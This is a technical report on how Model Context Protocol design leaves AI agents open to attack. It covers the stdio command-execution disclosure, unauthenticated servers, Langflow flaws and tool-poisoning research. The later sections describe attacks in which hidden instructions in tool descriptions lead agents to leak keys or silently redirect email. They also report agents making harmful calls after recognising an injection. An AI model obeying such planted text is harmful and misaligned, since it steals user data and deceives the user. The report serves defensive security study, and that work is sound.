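# How the design of agent–tool protocols leaves AI agents insecure by default

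## How an agent calls a tool, and what counts as a protocol-level flaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions. It might read files, search a mailbox, query a database or run code, then use the result to choose its next step. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to turn that text into actions. A *tool* is a piece of software that performs one such action on request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools. It specifies the format of the messages in which a provider describes a tool, an AI application calls it, and the tool returns a result.

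Each of these messages brings text written by one party into software controlled by another. That matters more for a language model than for most programs, because a model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot tell them apart with certainty. A weather forecast can do little harm by itself, but the agent that fetches it may also have access to the user's mail, and instructions hidden in the forecast could lead the agent to misuse that access.

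### From function calling to a shared standard

In 2023 OpenAI added "function calling" to its programming interface. A developer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. If the model selects one, it outputs the function's name and arguments in a structured form, and the developer's code runs the function. OpenAI's ChatGPT plug-ins did something similar for outside companies. Both tied each connector to one vendor. Developers might need N × M connectors to link N applications to M tools, so ten applications and a hundred tools could require a thousand. If they all support one common standard, they need only 110 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

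Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), published on 25 November 2024, launched MCP as the remedy for this duplication. Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created the protocol, taking some of their ideas from the Language Server Protocol, which code editors use to support new programming languages. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support a few weeks later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the fund's founders.

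Revisions of the Model Context Protocol specification carry dates instead of version numbers. Under the versioning rules, the date marks the last change that broke compatibility, and the maintainers may make compatible edits to the current text without changing the date. There have been five revisions: one in November 2024, three in 2025 (March, June and November), and the current one, 2026-07-28.

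Before the July 2026 revision, a client and a remote server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that tied the client to one machine. Operators of large services disliked this because they had to route each client back to the same machine or share session records among all their machines. Each request is now self-contained, with its own protocol version and list of capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. The revision also tightened the authorization rules and introduced a policy of normally keeping deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months. Clients and servers may support several revisions at once, so a weakness in an older revision does not disappear as soon as a newer one is released.

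Adoption has been quick. When the protocol moved to the new foundation, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (libraries for building clients and servers). By the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) put monthly downloads at close to half a billion. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million, which it called a fourfold increase within the year. These figures reflect developer activity better than the number of people who use MCP, because automated build systems also download the libraries, often many times a day. Anthropic's directory of servers for its Claude models listed just over 950, less than a tenth of the 10,000 counted in December.

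A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another that a different company built and runs. The remote agent interprets the request with its own model, and MCP's basic tool call has no such party.

### The parties to a call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page defines three roles. The *host* is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs one *client* for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one *server*, the program that offers tools. A server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. The user and the model are also involved, and the model often runs on another company's computers. The model is not a party to MCP, which governs messages between clients and servers. The host decides what to give the model and how to turn the model's output into a request.

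Two of the design principles on that page matter for security. Servers should be "extremely easy to build", with the host handling the complicated work. The host should also prevent any server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into another server. This separation restricts what servers receive much more than what they send, because the host also gathers context from all its clients, and the same model can receive text from a trusted company database alongside text from an unknown server.

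### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chat application about the weather in New York, and the application is connected to a weather server. This example comes from *Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tool calls. The messages below omit routine fields such as request numbers. Several times, the call crosses a *trust boundary*, a point where data or requests move between parties that should not fully trust each other.

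The client begins with a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its tool definitions, in this case a single one:

```json
{"tools": [{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get current weather information for a location",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}}
  }
}]}
```

The input schema specifies, in machine-readable form, the arguments the tool accepts, here one piece of text called `location`. The description is free prose. Both come from whoever wrote or runs the server, so they cross the trust boundary between server and host before the model has called anything.

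The host then copies the definition into the *context window*, the single stream of text that also contains the host's own instructions and the user's question. This step also crosses a boundary, between outside text and the model that will choose the next action. MCP does not specify a format for this step, so the server's "description" field reaches the model as ordinary text alongside everything else. Hiding an instruction in that field is called *tool poisoning*.

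The model reads the question, finds that a tool fits, and outputs the tool's name with an argument. It cannot send anything itself. The host receives this output and decides whether to act on it, so here too there is a boundary, and it is the last point at which ordinary code or the user can refuse the call. A cautious host would give the model's choice no more trust than the least trustworthy text in the context window, since any of that text may have influenced it. If the host goes ahead, the client sends:

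```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"arguments": {"location": "New York"},
            "name": "get_weather"}}
```

Data now moves in the other direction, from the user's application to the server's operator. The argument "New York" reveals little, but the model writes the arguments and can draw on anything in its context window, including a document the user opened an hour earlier.

The server may look up the answer in its own data or ask an outside weather service, across a boundary that the host cannot see. Then it returns the tool result:

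```json
{"isError": false,
 "content": [{
   "text": "Current weather in New York:\nTemperature: 72°F\nConditions: Partly cloudy",
   "type": "text"}]}
```

The host normally adds this text to the context window, and the model uses it to write its reply to the user. The result takes the same route as the tool definition, from server to host to model, but the server's operator may not have written it. A server that retrieves email or web pages can return text written by anyone who can send a message or publish a page.

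A server may also respond to a call by requesting information from the user. In one variant of the specification's example, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username before it will finish. The host passes the request to the user, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply included. Even a tool with a harmless name can therefore request information from a person through the host.

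Four terms recur in discussions of what can go wrong along this route. *Prompt injection* is text from an outside party that a model treats as an instruction. For instance, a forecast might also contain a request to open the user's calendar, which the model then carries out. A *confused deputy* is a program that is induced to use its authority for someone who lacks it, as when a host with access to the user's mail searches it because a stranger suggested it on a web page. *Provenance* is a record of who produced a piece of content and what it passed through. For the forecast, it might list the weather service that wrote the text and the server that relayed it. A rule is *enforceable* if deterministic code upholds it whatever the model outputs, as when the code that sends mail will not run without a click from the user. A rule against sending mail that exists only in the host's instructions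 to the model is not enforceable, however reliably the model complies.

### How binding the rules are

Technical standards use a few capitalised words whose meanings the Internet Engineering Task Force defined in a document called BCP 14. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that ignores it does not conform to the standard. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside and still conform, provided they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. MAY marks something that is entirely optional.

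The Model Context Protocol rules for tools spread these words unevenly over the route of the weather call.

| Where data crosses | Duties of the server | Duties of the client or host |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions arrive | MUST NOT vary the list from one connection to another | MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server; SHOULD show the user which tools the model can see |
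| The model's choice reaches the host | None | SHOULD keep a person in a position to deny the call; SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations |
| Arguments leave for the server | MUST validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | SHOULD show the arguments to the user first |
| The result returns | MUST sanitize outputs | SHOULD validate the result before the model receives it |

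Most of the mandatory duties fall on the server, the party a user has most reason to worry about. A hostile server author can ignore the duty to sanitize outputs, and the protocol gives the client no means of checking. The client and host act for the user and are in a position to check, yet nearly everything in their column is only a recommendation. The one exception in the table is a MUST rule about *tool annotations*, optional labels that a server supplies to describe how its tool behaves, for example that it only reads data. But that rule depends on which servers count as "trusted", and it leaves that decision to the implementer.

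The maintainers do set mandatory rules for clients elsewhere, when a program can check compliance. A server may mark certain arguments to be copied into the headers of a web request, and the standard defines a precise syntax for these marks. A client that uses the web transport MUST drop any tool whose marks break that syntax. This rule is fully enforceable because the client applies it before the model sees the tool.

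### What the protocol cannot enforce

The specification has included security principles since its first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024). Users must understand and consent to all access to their data and all operations. Hosts must obtain consent before exposing user data to a server or invoking any tool. It treats tools as "arbitrary code execution" that calls for matching caution. By November 2025 the maintainers had added a warning, in Model Context Protocol (2025), about how servers describe their tools' behaviour.

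The opening page of the Model Context Protocol specification, which describes the self-contained requests that the July 2026 revision introduced, lists security principles. Directly below them, the maintainers write that MCP itself "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They therefore say that implementers SHOULD build consent and authorization flows, access controls and data protections into their own products, document the security implications, and consider privacy when designing features.

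The principles are weaker still because they use "must" in lower case, and the same page gives the BCP 14 words their special meaning only in capitals. Read strictly, the sentence that hosts must obtain consent before invoking any tool is therefore a principle, not a requirement. The binding text on this subject is the rule for tool calls, under which there SHOULD always be a human in the loop. A host that runs every call without asking violates the principle but can still conform to the standard.

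Some limits on what a protocol can enforce are unavoidable. A message format cannot establish that a person read a dialog box, let alone understood it, and a server cannot inspect the host's screen. Other limits look more like decisions that the maintainers could change, and they have already changed one. Earlier revisions recommended, but did not require, that a server ask the user questions only while working on a request from that user's client. The July 2026 revision made this a requirement, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate, so a server can no longer send the user unprompted questions. The same release also prevents any proposal on the project's standards track from becoming final until the shared test suite for implementations includes a matching scenario. Such tests can show whether a client rejects a message that it must reject, but they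 cannot prove that a user consented. How much they cover depends on how many safety rules the maintainers write as checkable requirements.

### Telling a flaw in the standard from a flaw in a product

A vulnerability disclosed in software that uses MCP may come from the protocol or from elsewhere. A workable test is whether a program could have obeyed every MUST and MUST NOT in the specification revision that applied at the time and still have avoided the problem.

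If no program could follow the standard and avoid the unsafe behaviour, the standard *requires* that behaviour. A schema, for example, may refer to a further definition at a network address. The current revision forbids clients from fetching such references automatically. If it instead required them to, every conforming client would contact addresses chosen by the server's author, however carefully the client was programmed. Fixing a flaw of this kind takes a new revision, which every implementer then has to adopt.

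The standard *permits* unsafe behaviour, and leaves safety to implementers, when a program could avoid the problem but could also run into it without breaking a MUST. The host that never asks for approval is one example. Any departure from a SHOULD is another, because a program can ignore a SHOULD and still conform. A company can protect its own users against such a flaw immediately, but it cannot assume that the product at the other end of the connection has the same protection.

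If the program ran into the problem only by breaking a MUST, the *implementation* is at fault, and patching that product fixes it. For example, a weather server that passes the `location` text unchecked into a system command has broken the requirement to "validate all tool inputs". But that requirement is so broad that almost any mishandled argument breaks it. A rule with no testable criterion shifts blame to the implementer without giving much help, and a verdict based on such a rule deserves less weight than one based on a precise requirement.

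Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly separates defects in the specification from bugs in an implementation. It also refers to a list of intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not accept as vulnerabilities. For example, when a server runs as a process on the user's machine, the official development kits do not protect client and server from each other over the local connection. A behaviour the maintainers know about can therefore be dangerous without counting as a vulnerability under their rules.

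Most of the argument over "protocol-level flaws" is about behaviour that the standard permits. Many developers will build what the standard requires and little else. If a product that satisfies every MUST still behaves unsafely, then that behaviour is the standard's default, and "insecure by default" is a fair description, regardless of who is responsible for fixing it. MCP's defenders can argue that it is sensible to leave some safeguards to hosts because hosts differ. A coding assistant in a sealed test environment, for example, does not need the same approval dialogs as a banking application. That is a fair reason to prefer SHOULD in some places. The maintainers have not settled what counts as a protocol-level flaw either. The agenda of the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group includes how a client can verify a server's identity, and whether a change to a tool after approval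 is a versioning matter, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event.

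## Starting a local server and exposing one to the network

An agent's client must connect to a server before the agent can call a tool. MCP defines two standard *transports*, or ways to connect. In one, the client starts the server as a program on its own machine. In the other, the server is already running and listens at a network address. Both carry the same messages, but they depend on different assumptions about whom to trust.

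### Two ways to connect

The first transport is *stdio*, short for standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The host keeps a configuration entry for each server. For the weather server it might look like this:

```json
{"weather": {"command": "python", "args": ["weather_server.py"]}}
```

The client runs that command, writes requests to the program's standard input and reads replies from its standard output. Model Context Protocol's launch text of November 2024 introduced this arrangement, called stdio, and recommended that clients support it whenever possible. The current revision, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), keeps this arrangement and sets no rule about which commands a client may run or who may write the entry.

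The new program normally has the same privileges as the client, so whoever writes the entry can do anything on that machine that the host can. This is not a problem if the writer owns the machine, because they could run the same command in a terminal. The stdio transport assumes that only people entitled to run programs on the machine control the configuration.

With the HTTP transport, the server runs independently and accepts web requests, possibly from many clients. Anyone who can reach its address can send it a tool call unless the server checks who they are. Model Context Protocol sets three security rules for this transport. A server MUST validate the Origin header, which a browser uses to name the website a request came from. A server on a user's own machine SHOULD listen only on *localhost*, an address that other machines cannot reach. Servers SHOULD also authenticate all connections.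 The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), kept all three rules at the same strength.

The mandatory rule guards against DNS rebinding, in which a website gets a visitor's browser to talk to a server on the visitor's own machine. It gives little protection against a program that connects directly, because the program can omit the header, and the rule requires the server to refuse only when the header is present and invalid. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made the protocol's authorization scheme OPTIONAL, so a conforming HTTP server can rely entirely on its network to keep strangers out.

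### What OX Security found

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a disclosure about stdio. It describes a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP that lets attackers run commands on other people's machines.

The work began with GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own stdio server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers found that any operating-system command entered in that configuration ran on the machine hosting the application, even if it did not start an MCP server. The error message appeared only after the command had run. The researchers first suspected a connector library from LangChain, a framework for building agents, but then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's official development kit.

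OX Security then looked for other products in which an outsider could influence the configuration entry. Some were web applications that accepted entries from their users. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only network connections on its settings page, but OX found that its server also accepted stdio entries. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Text from a website could lead the agent to add an entry, and Windsurf then started the program named in it without further action by the user. OX also submitted a harmless test server to eleven registries, and nine accepted it.

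OX reports more than 30 disclosures to maintainers and at least ten CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its table lists ten products, but two share a CVE number, so it contains nine distinct records. OX listed three of the ten products as patched. These findings about individual products are better supported than the disclosure's larger figures.

| Figure | Basis | What it establishes |
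|---|---|---|
| Six live platforms | OX ran commands on them | Measured: these services were open to attack |
| Over 7,000 public servers | A search of internet-connected machines | Measured: outsiders could reach them |
| Over 150 million downloads | Download counts for software packages | Measured, but not a count of systems at risk |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | OX's estimate | Extrapolated |

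flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own security product, breaks the downloads down. It attributes 73 million to Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. On OX Security's report page, however, the 150 million belong to the official kits in four languages. If the breakdown is right, just over half come from third-party packages. These depend on the official kit, so a single installation could count twice. More importantly, a download does not show whether an application lets outsiders write its configuration, and without that there is no attack.

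The same post lists 7,374 public servers and describes them as confirmed vulnerable, whereas OX's announcement calls them "publicly accessible". The 200,000 figure is about 27 times as large. OX presents it as an upper limit, and the announcement doesn't show how it was calculated, so it is best read as a guess at the scale.

### Whose job is it to control the command?

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In a reply quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic said that starting a program is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design is a secure default. In another statement to OX, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic argued that there was no valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. Cursor, another code editor, also relied on the user accepting the edit. LangChain said that application authors must check untrusted input. FastMCP's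 maintainers pointed out that stdio is designed to start a process under the specification. Anthropic later advised caution with stdio in its security policy but did not change the code.

OX replied that "developers are not security engineers", and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to find and fix the same problem. It proposed changing the official libraries so that a client could run only servers described in a prepared manifest, or only commands from an approved list. Alternatively, developers who wanted to accept arbitrary commands would have to set a flag that labels this as dangerous. OX argued that one such change would have protected every project built on the libraries.

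In a comment under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a software developer argued that filtering start commands would break legitimate servers, and that an attacker who supplies both the command and the program can simply move the harmful code into the program. The second point is correct for a malicious server that a user installs, but not for a web application where the attacker supplies only a line of text. If that application ran only entries its developer had prepared, the attacker would have nothing useful to send.

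Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, already allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but OX got past this filter because one of the permitted programs can itself run other commands. A list of permitted program names is therefore weak protection. Listing complete entries, including arguments, is much stronger, but it would not suit a code editor whose users expect to add any server they like. Developers of such products would probably set the "dangerous" flag and continue as before. Existing applications would also need to upgrade to get any change in the libraries. A safer default would probably have prevented several of the holes OX found, but the claim that it would have protected everyone goes too far.

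In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, an independent analysis, Smimite describes the flaw more narrowly than OX's headline does, placing it in hosts that let untrusted input decide which program they launch. The products on OX's list all launch programs. An MCP server that never starts another server, such as the one Smimite audited, does not have this problem. Many of the "servers" in OX's figures are therefore probably what the protocol calls hosts. Smimite also notes that Anthropic's Python kit is missing from the list of affected products. But the module Smimite names is for building servers, and OX's complaint concerns the code that clients use to start them.

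It is fairly clear that the standard does not require the unsafe behaviour, because a program could obey every MUST and still avoid the problem. A stdio client has to launch a program, but nothing obliges it to take the command from a stranger. The closest mandatory rule, in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, is that a client offering one-click setup of local servers MUST show the exact command, without truncation, and get the user's approval before running it.

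That rule works for people at their own computers, but on a hosted platform, the person who approves the command may be the attacker who supplied it. The platform could follow the rule and still lose control of its machine. The rule also doesn't clearly cover Windsurf, where the agent edited a file and nobody used a setup button. Most of OX's cases therefore involve behaviour that the standard permits. OX mainly wanted changes to the libraries, which Anthropic could have made without revising the standard.

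### Servers that require no login

The stdio transport keeps other callers out because only the client holds the other end of the channel. An HTTP server lacks this protection unless its operator adds it. The rules for tools say that servers MUST control access, but an operator can claim that "anyone may call" is an access policy. Leaving out authentication is therefore a second unsafe default that the standard permits.

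Running remote MCP servers without authentication appears to be common. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers (roughly 4,650) had none. Not all of these are insecure, since a public weather service, for example, has little need for a password. The percentage does not separate such servers from those that clearly need authentication, such as one that queries a company's customer records.

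Other counts are less informative about MCP. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. That total includes databases, model servers and automation platforms, and Censys notes that exposure alone does not prove a system vulnerable. Automated risk scores are even less reliable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a study of 64,611 MCP servers in which existing scanners marked 96.89% as risky. The researchers judged those signals unreliable, and Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The 53% figure deserves more weight than the 96.89% because whether a server answers without a login is much easier to determine than whether it is "risky".

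Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and workflows, combined both defaults. Its settings page accepted stdio entries, and anyone could get a session without logging in. Langflow's developers meant it mainly for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. IBM owns the project and handles its vulnerability reports. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

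More disclosures followed over the summer:

- IBM's *Security Bulletin* on automatic login reported that Langflow's default setting gave anyone who could reach the server an administrator's token valid for 365 days.
- IBM (2026) reported in July that Langflow did not recheck MCP configuration files before starting the programs listed in them.
- In another bulletin, IBM found that the code guarding some MCP connections did not ask for a key under its default setting, "none", and treated callers without credentials as the administrator. IBM described this as an incomplete fix of an earlier problem.
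- OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81941* describes how ordinary users could run system commands through a stdio connection, despite two administrator settings meant to prevent exactly that.

On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws, which affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported that two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and that attackers could exploit them without an account. One let attackers bypass authentication and the other let them run code. IBM wrote that attackers could exploit one of the four through "model context protocol tool enumeration", meaning the `tools/list` request. Automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, despite a note in the code restricting its use to development.

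In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, Trent (2026) interprets the two critical flaws as steps in a single attack. Automatic login grants administrator rights, which give access to MCP tools that can create and run workflows containing code. IBM's published wording does not explicitly state this link, but the link is consistent with the default settings. As of 30 October, neither flaw was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, though six other Langflow flaws were.

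IBM was responsible for fixing much of this. Nothing in MCP calls for logging strangers in as administrators, and several of the flaws broke Langflow's own access rules. But Langflow could have had no login at all and still followed the transport's mandatory rules. The sequence of fixes also suggests why defaults matter more than individual patches. Trent notes that earlier fixes made the automatic token expire sooner but did not close off the way to get one. Automatic login stayed on by default until version 1.13.0.

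### Safer defaults

Sandboxing limits the damage a local server can do, even if an attacker moves harmful code from the command that starts the server into the program itself. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends (SHOULD) but does not require that clients run local servers with minimal access to files and the network, and let users grant more where a tool needs it.

Some libraries have gone further on their own. By default, ExMCP passes a new server only a short list of environment variables, the settings a program inherits from the one that started it. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these variables, and OffSeq lists the theft of such credentials from them among the consequences for Langflow. A developer using ExMCP has to choose explicitly to pass more of them.

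An HTTP server that listens only on localhost is closed to other machines, but other programs on the same machine can still reach it. The security guidance therefore suggests stdio, an access token or a restricted local channel. Localhost restrictions can also fail. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists a flaw that bypassed a "localhost-only" rule.

Trent recommends authentication on every remote MCP endpoint, for example through OAuth, a common standard for delegated access. Requiring it everywhere would inconvenience developers who are testing a server on a laptop. A narrower rule could require authentication only when a server listens beyond localhost, and a test suite could check this by sending one request without credentials. The operator of a public weather service would then have to turn authentication off deliberately.

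## Tool descriptions that the model reads as instructions

A server that starts safely and accepts calls only from its own client can still cause harm once the host loads its tool definitions, because the model reads the text that the server's author wrote in them.

### One text with two jobs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines a tool's description field as "human-readable", but the model depends on it too. The model cannot see the tool's code, so it must decide from the definition alone whether to call the tool and with which arguments. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes tool schemas as "behavioral instructions" for this reason. MCP's maintainers also rely on the model reading descriptions. For example, they advise developers of a shopping-cart tool to state in the description how long a cart lasts, so that the model knows this before it creates one.

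Small changes to a tool's description can greatly affect how often a model uses it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports an experiment in which models chose between identical tools, one of which had an extra sentence in its description praising it and encouraging its use. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

Few people would call that sentence an attack, and honest developers also want the model to choose their tools. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the term *implicit* tool poisoning for descriptions that exaggerate to get the model to call a tool, and *explicit* tool poisoning for those that contain harmful instructions. It gives a real example of the implicit kind, in which two servers look up programming documentation. One server's description is full of praise and rules about when to use it, and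 a model may pick that server even when the user has asked for the other by name. A filter will struggle to tell this kind of advertising from an attack, because descriptions are partly meant to steer the model's choice.

The host decides which parts of a tool's definition to give the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. All eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

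Users see much less than the model does. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven clients in November 2025. A few showed descriptions on a configuration page during setup. Before running a call, Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed all of its arguments, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Cursor and Langflow showed less than that.

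| Part of the definition | Stated purpose | Does the model receive it? | What the user typically sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the tool | Yes | The name, sometimes simplified |
| Title and icons | Display | Not needed for a call | Whatever the host chooses to display |
| Description | Explains the tool to people | Yes, normally word for word | Sometimes the text at setup, rarely at approval |
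| Input schema | Defines the arguments | Yes, including their names and descriptions | Only the values in a particular call, often partly hidden |

The user is unlikely to see a tool's "human-readable" description when deciding whether to approve a call. The standard allows this because a list of names satisfies its recommendation to show users which tools the model can see, and its mandatory rule about untrusted annotations does not cover descriptions or schemas.

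### The disclosures of spring 2025

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read private files, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool in a spare argument. Cursor's agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

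This broke the principle that users understand and consent to every use of their data, since the user had knowingly agreed only to adding two numbers. Invariant Labs wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier were also susceptible, but both experiments it described used Cursor.

Later that month, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* showed that a tool's description can do harm before anyone calls the tool. Researchers at the security firm wrote a description that gave false information about the user's computer and led the model to add a damaging instruction to system commands it wrote for other purposes. Every client they tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the description.

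Trail of Bits argued that this broke two of MCP's promises. The first is that a tool can act only after the user has agreed to call it, but an approval dialog for the malicious tool gives no protection if the model never calls that tool. The second is that the host keeps servers isolated from each other, which fails if one server's text can change what the model does with another's tools. A user might still notice the altered command before it runs, but Trail of Bits doubted that this would help much, because many coding tools can run commands without asking and people often consult an assistant about subjects they don't know well.

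On 30 May, Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, extended the finding to the rest of the definition. Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, put instructions in four parts of a tool's input schema and tried each in Cursor:

- In an argument's data type, the instruction made the schema invalid, and Cursor rejected the tool.
- In the list of required arguments, it influenced the model, but Cursor then refused the call because it contained an unknown argument.
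- In an extra field that Kosman had invented, it worked.
- In an argument's name, it also worked, although the description was harmless.

The last result is the hardest to address by filtering definitions, because there is no suspicious sentence to remove. A schema should tell a program what form the arguments take, and Kosman criticizes MCP for treating a correctly formed schema as a safe one. Cursor's two refusals show that ordinary code can stop some of these attacks, but Kosman notes that the specification does not require clients to make such checks.

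All three disclosures concern behaviour that the standard permits but does not require. A conforming host could withhold a description, rewrite it or refuse the tool. But the description is MCP's main way of explaining a tool to a model, so most developers will pass it to the model unchanged.

### How one server can change the use of another's tools

In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The addition tool's description included a false rule that all email had to go to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not mention the change, which appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call.

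The email server worked correctly, and the malicious server did not need to be called. The servers remained separate, but both tools' definitions were in the same context window. Nothing in that window limits a sentence in one tool's description to that tool, and the model cannot reliably recognize that a calculator's developer has no authority over the user's email.

Commenting on the disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison linked this to the confused deputy problem. He wrote that combining tools that act for the user with text from untrusted sources effectively lets attackers do whatever they like with those tools.

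This makes it hard to judge servers one at a time. A calculator that cannot read files or use the network may be harmless on its own, but when it is connected to an agent that also handles email and company records, it can influence what the agent does with both. Each new server therefore changes the risk of those already connected, even if their code stays the same.

### How often tool poisoning works

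*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning. It contains 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each case paired a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, whose definition the researchers placed in the model's prompt next to the server's real ones. The poisoned tool itself never ran, and an attack counted as successful only if the model called a *legitimate* tool to do the harm.

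The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective kind changed an argument in a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. It worked in 46.7% of cases, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds that led the model to call a different tool. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction and carried on with the user's request.

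Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The pattern was less clear for model size in their data, since the larger Qwen3-14b resisted attacks better than Qwen3-8b.

MCPTox recorded which calls the models requested but not what happened when the calls ran. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli measured what happened by testing 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using the eleven frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict. The drop from MCPTox's 36.5% does not show progress, because the two studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success.

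Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, so greater capability evidently does not have to make a model more vulnerable, although the MCPTox results had suggested it might. But newer models are not always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, about twice its predecessor's 21.6%. The scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model would resist a new kind of attack.

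The study counts three outcomes of different severity as "success". In 255 cases, just under 3% of all verdicts, a planted secret reached the researchers' server. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, it issued a call that served the attack, but most of these calls went to dummy tools that could not send anything. The 3% is therefore a minimum rate of theft under these conditions, and the combined 22.9% is a better estimate of how often the agent acted on the poisoned text.

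Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the tool description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

There is some disagreement about how much the client, the software around the model, matters. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tried four attacks on each of seven clients and rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Four of the five unsafe results were in Cursor. But Cursor ran its own default selection of models, while most of the other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the client from that of the model. The researchers also credit the model's refusal for blocking the theft of files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue.

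Shaikh and Montaruli's study is better suited to this question because it ran the same models through every framework. Nine of its twelve set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected descriptions. These averages hide some large differences, such as a gap of up to 36.5 percentage points between those nine set-ups for Llama 4 Maverick. Finished products also add approval screens and access limits that a bare framework lacks. The model seems to matter most when there are no other safeguards, as was usually the case in these tests.

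Better models will probably not solve the whole problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on WebMCP, a related scheme in which web pages offer tools to agents. Newer models were less easily misled by a description's wording in three of five tests, with no change in the other two. Attacks that exploited the way pages register tools still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

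### What the remedies cost

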